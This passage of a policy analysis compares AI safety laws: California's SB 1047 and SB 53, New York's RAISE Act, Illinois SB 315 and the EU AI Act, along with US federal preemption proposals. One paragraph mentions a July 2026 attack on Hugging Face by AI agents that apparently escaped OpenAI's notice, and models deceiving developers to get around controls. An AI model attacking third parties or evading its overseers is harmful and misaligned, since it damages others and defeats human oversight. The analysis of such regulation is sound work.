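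Congress has avoided this kind of reform before. Before the 2008 financial crisis, sellers of mortgage securities chose and paid the agencies that rated them, and the agencies gave many of the securities top grades. Two years later, Congress told the Securities and Exchange Commission to study a system in which sellers would be assigned an agency, but the commission never adopted one.

Senate confirmation would make it harder to install the head of the office quietly, and senators could question a nominee in public about ties to the laboratories. But the president could still dismiss the head, so confirmation wouldn't make the head independent, and a slow Senate could leave the post empty for months. Confirmation also wouldn't have kept CAISI's reports public. To do that, the bill would need to require the office to publish its test results by fixed dates, with anything dangerous redacted.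 An administration that wanted to stop publishing would then have to break the law or ask Congress to change it.

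## What state and European laws kept and dropped

California's legislature passed two bills on advanced AI by Senator Scott Wiener: SB 1047 in 2024, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed, and SB 53 in 2025, which he signed. The pair is the closest thing to a before-and-after test of the objections, because the contents changed a great deal while the author, governor and subject stayed the same. The test is loose, though, because a new president took office and another year of lobbying and AI progress passed between the two bills, and because legislators seldom write down why they dropped a clause.

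### How SB 1047 shrank

SB 1047 originally placed heavy requirements on developers before training began. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024) describes the version of 20 March 2024. Before training, a developer had to decide whether it could rule out certain dangerous abilities in the planned model, such as helping to make a weapon that could cause mass casualties, and certify its answer under penalty of perjury. If it could not rule them out, it needed security measures, a written safety protocol and a way to shut the model down. It could not start training while an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained.

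These duties applied to models above 10^26 operations, and to any model likely to do about as well on common benchmarks with less compute. A new Frontier Model Division in the state's technology department would have read the certificates, written safety guidance, accredited private certifiers and advised the attorney general about violations. The division could not approve or forbid a model, so even this version did not require approval before deployment. Developers judged their own models, and the attorney general could take them to court.

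Legislators then reworked the bill several times. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee proposed placing the Division under a new Board of Frontier Models and requiring outside audits from 2028. In August 2024 Wiener removed the Division altogether. Nathan Calvin, who worked for the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, a sponsor of the bill, attributes the removal in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* to people who worried about "excessive institutional overhead". Under the amended bill, the existing Government Operations Agency would update the compute threshold, issue guidance and write binding rules for auditors. The amendments kept the Board to oversee that work and expanded it from five members to nine.

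The drafters made other changes in August in response to complaints. They removed the penalty of perjury and replaced "reasonable assurance" against harm with "reasonable care", the usual standard in negligence cases. Critics had worried about premature enforcement, so the drafters limited civil penalties to violations that caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety. To protect open-source developers, they exempted anyone who spent less than $10 million on computing power to fine-tune an existing model, and they barred agencies from changing that figure. Calvin wanted the bill to pass, so his overview is good evidence of which complaints the drafters tried to answer, but much weaker evidence that those complaints were right.

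The customer checks were still in the version of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) that both chambers passed. It required anyone who ran a large cluster to identify any customer using enough computing power to train a covered model. The operator had to ask for payment details, an email address, a telephone number and a business purpose, and find out whether the customer planned to train one. It also had to log IP addresses and times of access, keep its records for seven years, show them to the attorney general on request and be able to shut down the customer's machines.

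This was much narrower than the federal cloud proposal of January 2024. A student who rented a single chip would not have had to tell the operator anything. But the bill set no period over which an operator should add up a customer's use, so a company that used its chips only to answer users' questions might eventually have had to give the operator information too.

### The governor's reasons

The Assembly passed SB 1047 by 48–16 and the Senate by 30–9, according to Tech Policy Press. Newsom (2024), in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, objected mainly to the bill's choice of models. He argued that a law covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", since smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill applied strict standards to the most basic functions of a large system, whether or not anyone used it in a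 high-risk setting.

The first complaint is essentially Hooker's objection to compute thresholds. The March version would have partly addressed it by covering smaller models that performed as well as the large ones, but legislators replaced that test with one based on cost. At Heim and Koessler's price of $70 million for 10^26 operations, a model would have needed about 1.4 × 10^26 operations to cost more than $100 million and come under the final bill. The complaint about high-risk settings is weaker, because a thief can steal a model's weights before anyone has used the model.

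Newsom agreed with Wiener that the state could not wait for a catastrophe, and wrote that California might have to act alone if Congress did nothing. He mentioned the Board and the duties on computing providers when he summarised the bill, but criticised neither, so claims that he vetoed SB 1047 to prevent surveillance or a new bureaucracy are guesses.

### What SB 53 changed

After the veto, Newsom convened the experts who wrote *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*. Skadden's *Landmark California AI Safety Legislation May Serve as a Model* (2025) calls SB 53 partly a product of their recommendations. Newsom signed the bill exactly a year after the veto, and it took effect in January 2026.

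The law (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025) still sets its threshold at 10^26 operations. Every frontier developer must publish a short report with each new model and tell the state about critical safety incidents. A large frontier developer, whose corporate group earned more than $500 million in the previous year, must also publish and follow a safety framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risk. Normally every three months, it must also send the state a summary of how it has assessed the risks from using its own models internally.

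The reports go to the Office of Emergency Services (OES), which normally coordinates the response to disasters such as earthquakes and wildfires. California kept only the mildest of the five powers that an oversight body can hold. OES reviews incident reports and may pass them on, but SB 53 gives it no power to test a model, order a correction or stop a release. Stanford Law School's *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* (2026) also finds that the law creates no dedicated regulator and does not require developers to be able to shut a model down.

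SB 53 does not require compute reporting in the strict sense either. It uses the threshold of 10^26 operations only to determine which developers have its other duties. A developer that crosses the threshold need not tell the state that it has done so, or ever disclose how much compute it used.

The table matches each main feature of SB 53 with the objections it answers. A link counts as documented if the reason for the feature appears in the law's text or came from a drafter, a sponsor or a close observer.

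| Feature of SB 53 | Objection | Evidence for the link |
|---|---|---|
| No Frontier Model Division | Too much bureaucracy | Documented by Calvin for SB 1047 |
| No Board of Frontier Models | Too much bureaucracy | Inferred |
| No customer checks | Surveillance of people who rent computing power | Inferred |
| No outside audits | Cost and exposure of secrets | Inferred |
| No damages or duty of reasonable care | Burden on developers | Partly documented, see below |
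| Heaviest duties only above $500 million in revenue | Burden on small companies | Documented in the law's findings |
| Incident and internal-risk reports exempt from public-records requests | Exposure of sensitive information | Documented in the law |
| Threshold of 10^26 operations kept | Compute is a poor measure of danger | Objection documented by Newsom, but hardly answered |

On liability, Carnegie Endowment (2025) observed that state bills had moved toward transparency partly in response to the controversy over SB 1047. Under that bill, the attorney general could have sought damages and, for a first violation, a fine of up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, or up to $100 million if that cost was $1 billion. SB 53 caps the fine at $1 million per violation, and only the attorney general can sue for it.

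Newsom's best-documented objection had the least effect, since he signed SB 53 with the same 10^26 threshold. The law's only concession is that the Department of Technology must recommend updates to the definitions every year, starting in 2027, and consider whether outsiders could verify which developers the law covers. Newsom could reasonably reply that a crude threshold matters less when the duties are light, which is how Heim and Koessler defend thresholds in general.

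SB 53 handles the objection about fine-tuning worse than the vetoed bill did. It drops the $10 million floor for fine-tuning and uses the same ambiguous wording as the FRONTIER Act to count later modifications. In California, though, a student who fine-tunes a huge open model would have little to fear, because the law's civil penalties apply only to large frontier developers.

The definition of a reportable incident also became much narrower. Under SB 1047, a developer would have had 72 hours to report the theft of a model's weights, a serious failure of its controls or unrequested behaviour by the model, if the incident demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm. SB 53 allows 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. It counts theft of weights and loss of control only if they lead to death or bodily injury. The other reportable incidents are harm on a catastrophic scale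 and a model deceiving its developer to get around controls in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

OpenAI would probably not have had to report the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face under these rules. Nobody died or was hurt, and the damage was far below $1 billion. Only the clause on deception could have applied, and only if the agents had deceived OpenAI rather than escaped its notice. Under SB 1047 the attack would very probably have been reportable, as long as the models were expensive enough for the bill to cover them. The narrower definition reduces paperwork, but it probably excludes the best-known AI incident since the law took effect.

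### The first year of compliance

The industry was divided over SB 53. According to the United States Studies Centre's *Landmark laws for AI transparency*, Anthropic supported it early but preferred a consistent federal approach. OpenAI and Meta mildly supported it but warned about a patchwork of state laws, while industry lobby groups remained opposed. Complying was fairly easy for the leading laboratories because most had already published safety frameworks voluntarily.

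The main criticism since then has been that companies can satisfy the law with thin documents. Bullock, who favours light regulation, says a company can cover every topic on the statutory list without meaningfully explaining how it reduces risk. He cites xAI's barebones framework as an example and sees no realistic way for California to demand more detail.

The state also does not check whether companies keep the promises they do make. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) predicted that enforcement would depend on news reports, whistleblowers' tips and the attorney general's suspicions. SB 53 makes those tips more likely by protecting employees who report violations, but a whistleblower can do little about a framework that promises almost nothing.

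The penalties make this problem worse. A large developer can be fined for failing to follow its own framework, so a specific promise carries a legal risk that a vague one does not. Suppose one company promises to delay any model that fails a particular hacking test, while another promises "appropriate safeguards". The attorney general can check only the first promise, so the first company's lawyers may advise it to use vaguer wording.

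In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, made the first prominent accusation under the law. It alleged that OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that the company's framework promised for models with high hacking ability. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous and that the safeguards applied only if a model could also act on its own for long periods. The group could make its case only because OpenAI's framework was detailed enough to argue about.

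As of early December 2026, California's attorney general does not appear to have brought a case under SB 53. That could mean companies complied or nobody looked hard enough for violations. Starting in January 2027, OES must publish a yearly summary of incidents, without company names. Until the first one comes out, the public cannot tell how many reports OES has received.

### New York and Illinois

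New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act went through a similar change. The version the legislature passed in 2025 would have barred the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December on condition that legislators amend it. In a memorandum quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), she complained that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity". The amendments, which she signed in March 2026, dropped the ban and brought the act close to California's. The link between objection and change is therefore well documented in New York's case.

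But New York created an office responsible for the law, something California had given up. The New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, which amends the law, places the office within the Department of Financial Services, which supervises banks and insurers. From January 2027, frontier developers must report incidents to the office within 72 hours. Large developers must also file a statement every two years naming their main owners and contacts for officials, and they may not develop or operate a frontier model in New York without a current statement. This is a registration requirement rather than approval of the model, since the listed contents of the statement do not cover safety.

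The office may be easier to fund than the federal testing center because the large developers must share the cost of running it, so it does not depend entirely on what legislators are willing to spend each year. This also gives the companies a reason to complain about the size of the office, and possibly some influence over it.

New York may also be better able to deal with documents that lack detail. Its law requires a framework to describe "in detail" how a developer handles each topic, whereas California's requires only a description of how the developer approaches them. The new office can also make rules (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). Bullock doubts that a state financial regulator can supervise Californian software companies as rigorously as the Commerce Department could. The state regulator has experience with banks' cybersecurity, but that is very different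 from judging whether a model could help with a biological weapon.

Illinois went further by restoring outside audits. Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 in July 2026, and Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) reports that large developers must hire an independent auditor every year from January 2028 to check their compliance with the law. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) reports that the duty to have a framework also begins in 2028, while disclosures to the state and whistleblower protections begin in 2027.

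The audits could show whether a company follows its framework, which nobody systematically checks in California. But the Illinois law relies on "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", and few of these exist for AI safety. Bullock thinks the audit provisions are well designed but points out that the law gives no agency explicit power to write more detailed rules. Illinois will depend on auditors whom the developers choose and pay, and it won't have the licensing system in the federal bills.

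The table compares the three state laws with the European one. The Illinois reporting deadline and fines come from the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* (2026).

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notice that a model has crossed the threshold | No | No | No | Within two weeks |
| Usual deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | Without undue delay |
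| Outside check | None required | None required | Yearly audit from 2028 | Commission may evaluate the model |
| Largest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Start | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027 | Duties August 2025, enforcement August 2026 |

### The European alternative

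The EU kept most of what California dropped. Companies must notify the AI Office of any model trained with more than 10^25 operations. The office is a department of the European Commission and supervises general-purpose models for all 27 member states. National authorities still supervise many of the products built with those models. The EU answered the question that now divides Congress by putting the models themselves under one central office.

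Duties for new general-purpose models began on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until a year later. Providers of models already on the market in August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to do the following:

- demand documents and information from a provider;
- evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, with access through the provider's interface or to the source code;
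- require the provider to comply with the law or to reduce a serious risk;
- restrict a model, or have the provider withdraw or recall it;
- fine a provider that breaks the rules, ignores a request or refuses access.

The Commission may evaluate a model if documents have not settled whether the provider complies, or to investigate a systemic risk, for instance after a warning from its panel of independent scientists. It can start by talking informally with the provider. The EU has a strong central office, but providers do not need the Commission's permission before releasing a model. The objection that such an office would delay every new product therefore does not fit the AI Act well, although fear of a later recall might still make companies cautious.

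The European fines are much larger than the American ones. A company with a worldwide turnover of $20 billion could owe up to $600 million, compared with $1 million for a violation in California. Ignoring the European rules is therefore much riskier, but an official's mistake can also do more harm. The EU's main safeguard is that a provider can challenge the Commission's decisions in the EU's courts, which can cancel or reduce a fine.

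According to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, the EU "scrambled" to adapt its AI Act to generative models after ChatGPT's release, and companies have complained about the results ever since. In July 2025 Meta refused to sign the code of practice that explains how providers can comply, arguing that it created legal uncertainty and went beyond the act. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, while OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the whole code. Dozens of European companies, including Airbus and Mistral, asked for a two-year pause in parts of the act, but the Commission refused to postpone the duties due to start in August 2025.

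The office appears to have imposed no fine or restriction on a frontier model in the first four months of enforcement. Investigating a complex model could easily take longer than that, so it is too early to say whether the office is too weak, too harsh or neither. The EU is a good example of how to write these powers into law, but so far there is almost no evidence of how its officials use them.

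### The argument over one national rule

American opponents of state AI laws have tried to remove them through the president, the courts and Congress. In December 2025 Trump signed an executive order that set up a Justice Department task force to challenge them in court. The order also told the Commerce Department to identify the most burdensome laws and threatened some of the affected states' broadband funding. But an executive order cannot repeal a state statute. Hochul signed the RAISE Act days later, as National Law Review notes, and Illinois passed its own law the following spring.

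The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz has argued that state AI laws may violate the Constitution by placing an excessive burden on interstate commerce. That would be hard to prove for SB 53. In National Pork Producers Council v. Ross (2023), the Supreme Court upheld California's ban on selling pork from tightly confined pigs, although nearly all of the affected farms were in other states. Some challenges based on excessive burdens remain possible, but publishing a safety framework is a much smaller burden than rebuilding barns to comply with the pork law.

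Congress could settle the matter through preemption, in which federal law overrides state law. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. Representatives Obernolte and Trahan released a narrower discussion draft in June 2026. For three years, it would have overridden state laws "specifically regulating" the development of AI models, but left general laws and rules on the use of AI in place.

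In Bloomberg Government's *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, Obernolte and Trahan praised the states' work as serious but argued that the risks of AI cross state lines, and that only a law written by both parties would survive changes of government. The companies also complain that if every state had its own threshold, deadlines and forms, a developer would spend a lot of time reporting the same facts in different ways.

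The state laws differ little so far. Davis Wright Tremaine calls the three laws "substantially harmonized" and, in effect, a national standard. They share the 10^26 threshold and the $500 million revenue test, and reporting an incident within 72 hours meets the usual deadline in all three. California also lets OES accept compliance with an equivalent federal reporting rule in place of its own, and New York's law does much the same but still requires a copy of each report. States can therefore avoid much of the duplication without Congress displacing their laws. The objection to a patchwork of state laws would be stronger if another ten states passed laws that differed more. California evidently sees some value in a single rule, because SB 53 bars its cities and counties from adopting their own rules on how developers manage catastrophic risk.

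Critics of the June draft worried about what states would lose. In Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, a safety group, said a national standard "should protect at least as much as it preempts". He said states already did more than the draft would in areas such as child safety and consumer protection.

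How much the states would lose depended on the vague phrase "specifically regulating". Bullock could find no earlier preemption law that used it, so nobody could be sure how courts would read it. He would accept Congress replacing state laws on catastrophic risk with federal rules on the same subjects, but he expected judges to read the clause more broadly than that. In the Future of Privacy Forum's example, a state law on how companies offer a chatbot to the public would probably survive, but one that required changes in how they train it might not.

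Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* proposes a clearer boundary. Federal law would take over narrow matters of national security, such as hacking, weapons and loss of control, and states would keep everything else. Complying with the federal rules would not protect a company from lawsuits under state law. The division is sensible, but it would still displace most of SB 53, which is almost entirely about those national security matters.

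### The proposals of November 2026

The FRONTIER Act of July 2026 also contained a preemption clause. Lau and colleagues cite a Politico report that Trahan's new version would displace only state laws less strict than the federal one. This implies the clause as introduced could displace stricter laws too. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes by the end of November.

On 19 November, the day Trahan released the summary of her revisions, Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published an outline of another bill, the SAFE AI Act. It would require safety frameworks and incident reports, with civil penalties for violations, and would give the government a targeted emergency power to stop dangerous models. Jacobs calls the proposal "a floor – not a ceiling" in her office's *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). Maloy, a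 Republican, says it leaves room for Utah and other states to set their own safeguards, so letting states go further has at least some Republican support.

Letting stricter state laws stand would remove the strongest argument against a federal law, that it might leave people with less protection than they have now. But companies would still not have a single rule, and a court may struggle to decide which of two laws is stricter. The June draft would have allowed 15 days to report an incident, with fines of up to $1 million for each day of a violation. New York allows only 72 hours, but its law does not specify that a continuing violation counts again each day. So New York's deadline is stricter, but the federal fine could be much larger after a few days. Drafters could avoid this problem by comparing the laws one duty at a time, so that New York's deadline would survive even if the federal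 fine also applied.

Congress had not passed either proposal by early December. The SAFE AI Act was still an outline, and its sponsors were asking for comments on the forthcoming text. In November, House members launched an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus with more than two dozen members from both parties, though a caucus cannot pass bills. Lau and colleagues say some incoming committee leaders were lobbying against a special panel on AI because they wanted to protect their own committees' authority.

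Any bill that has not passed when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Democrats will then hold at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. They can pass a bill in the House without Republican votes, but will need at least four Republican senators to overcome a filibuster. To override a veto by Trump, they would need up to 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate.
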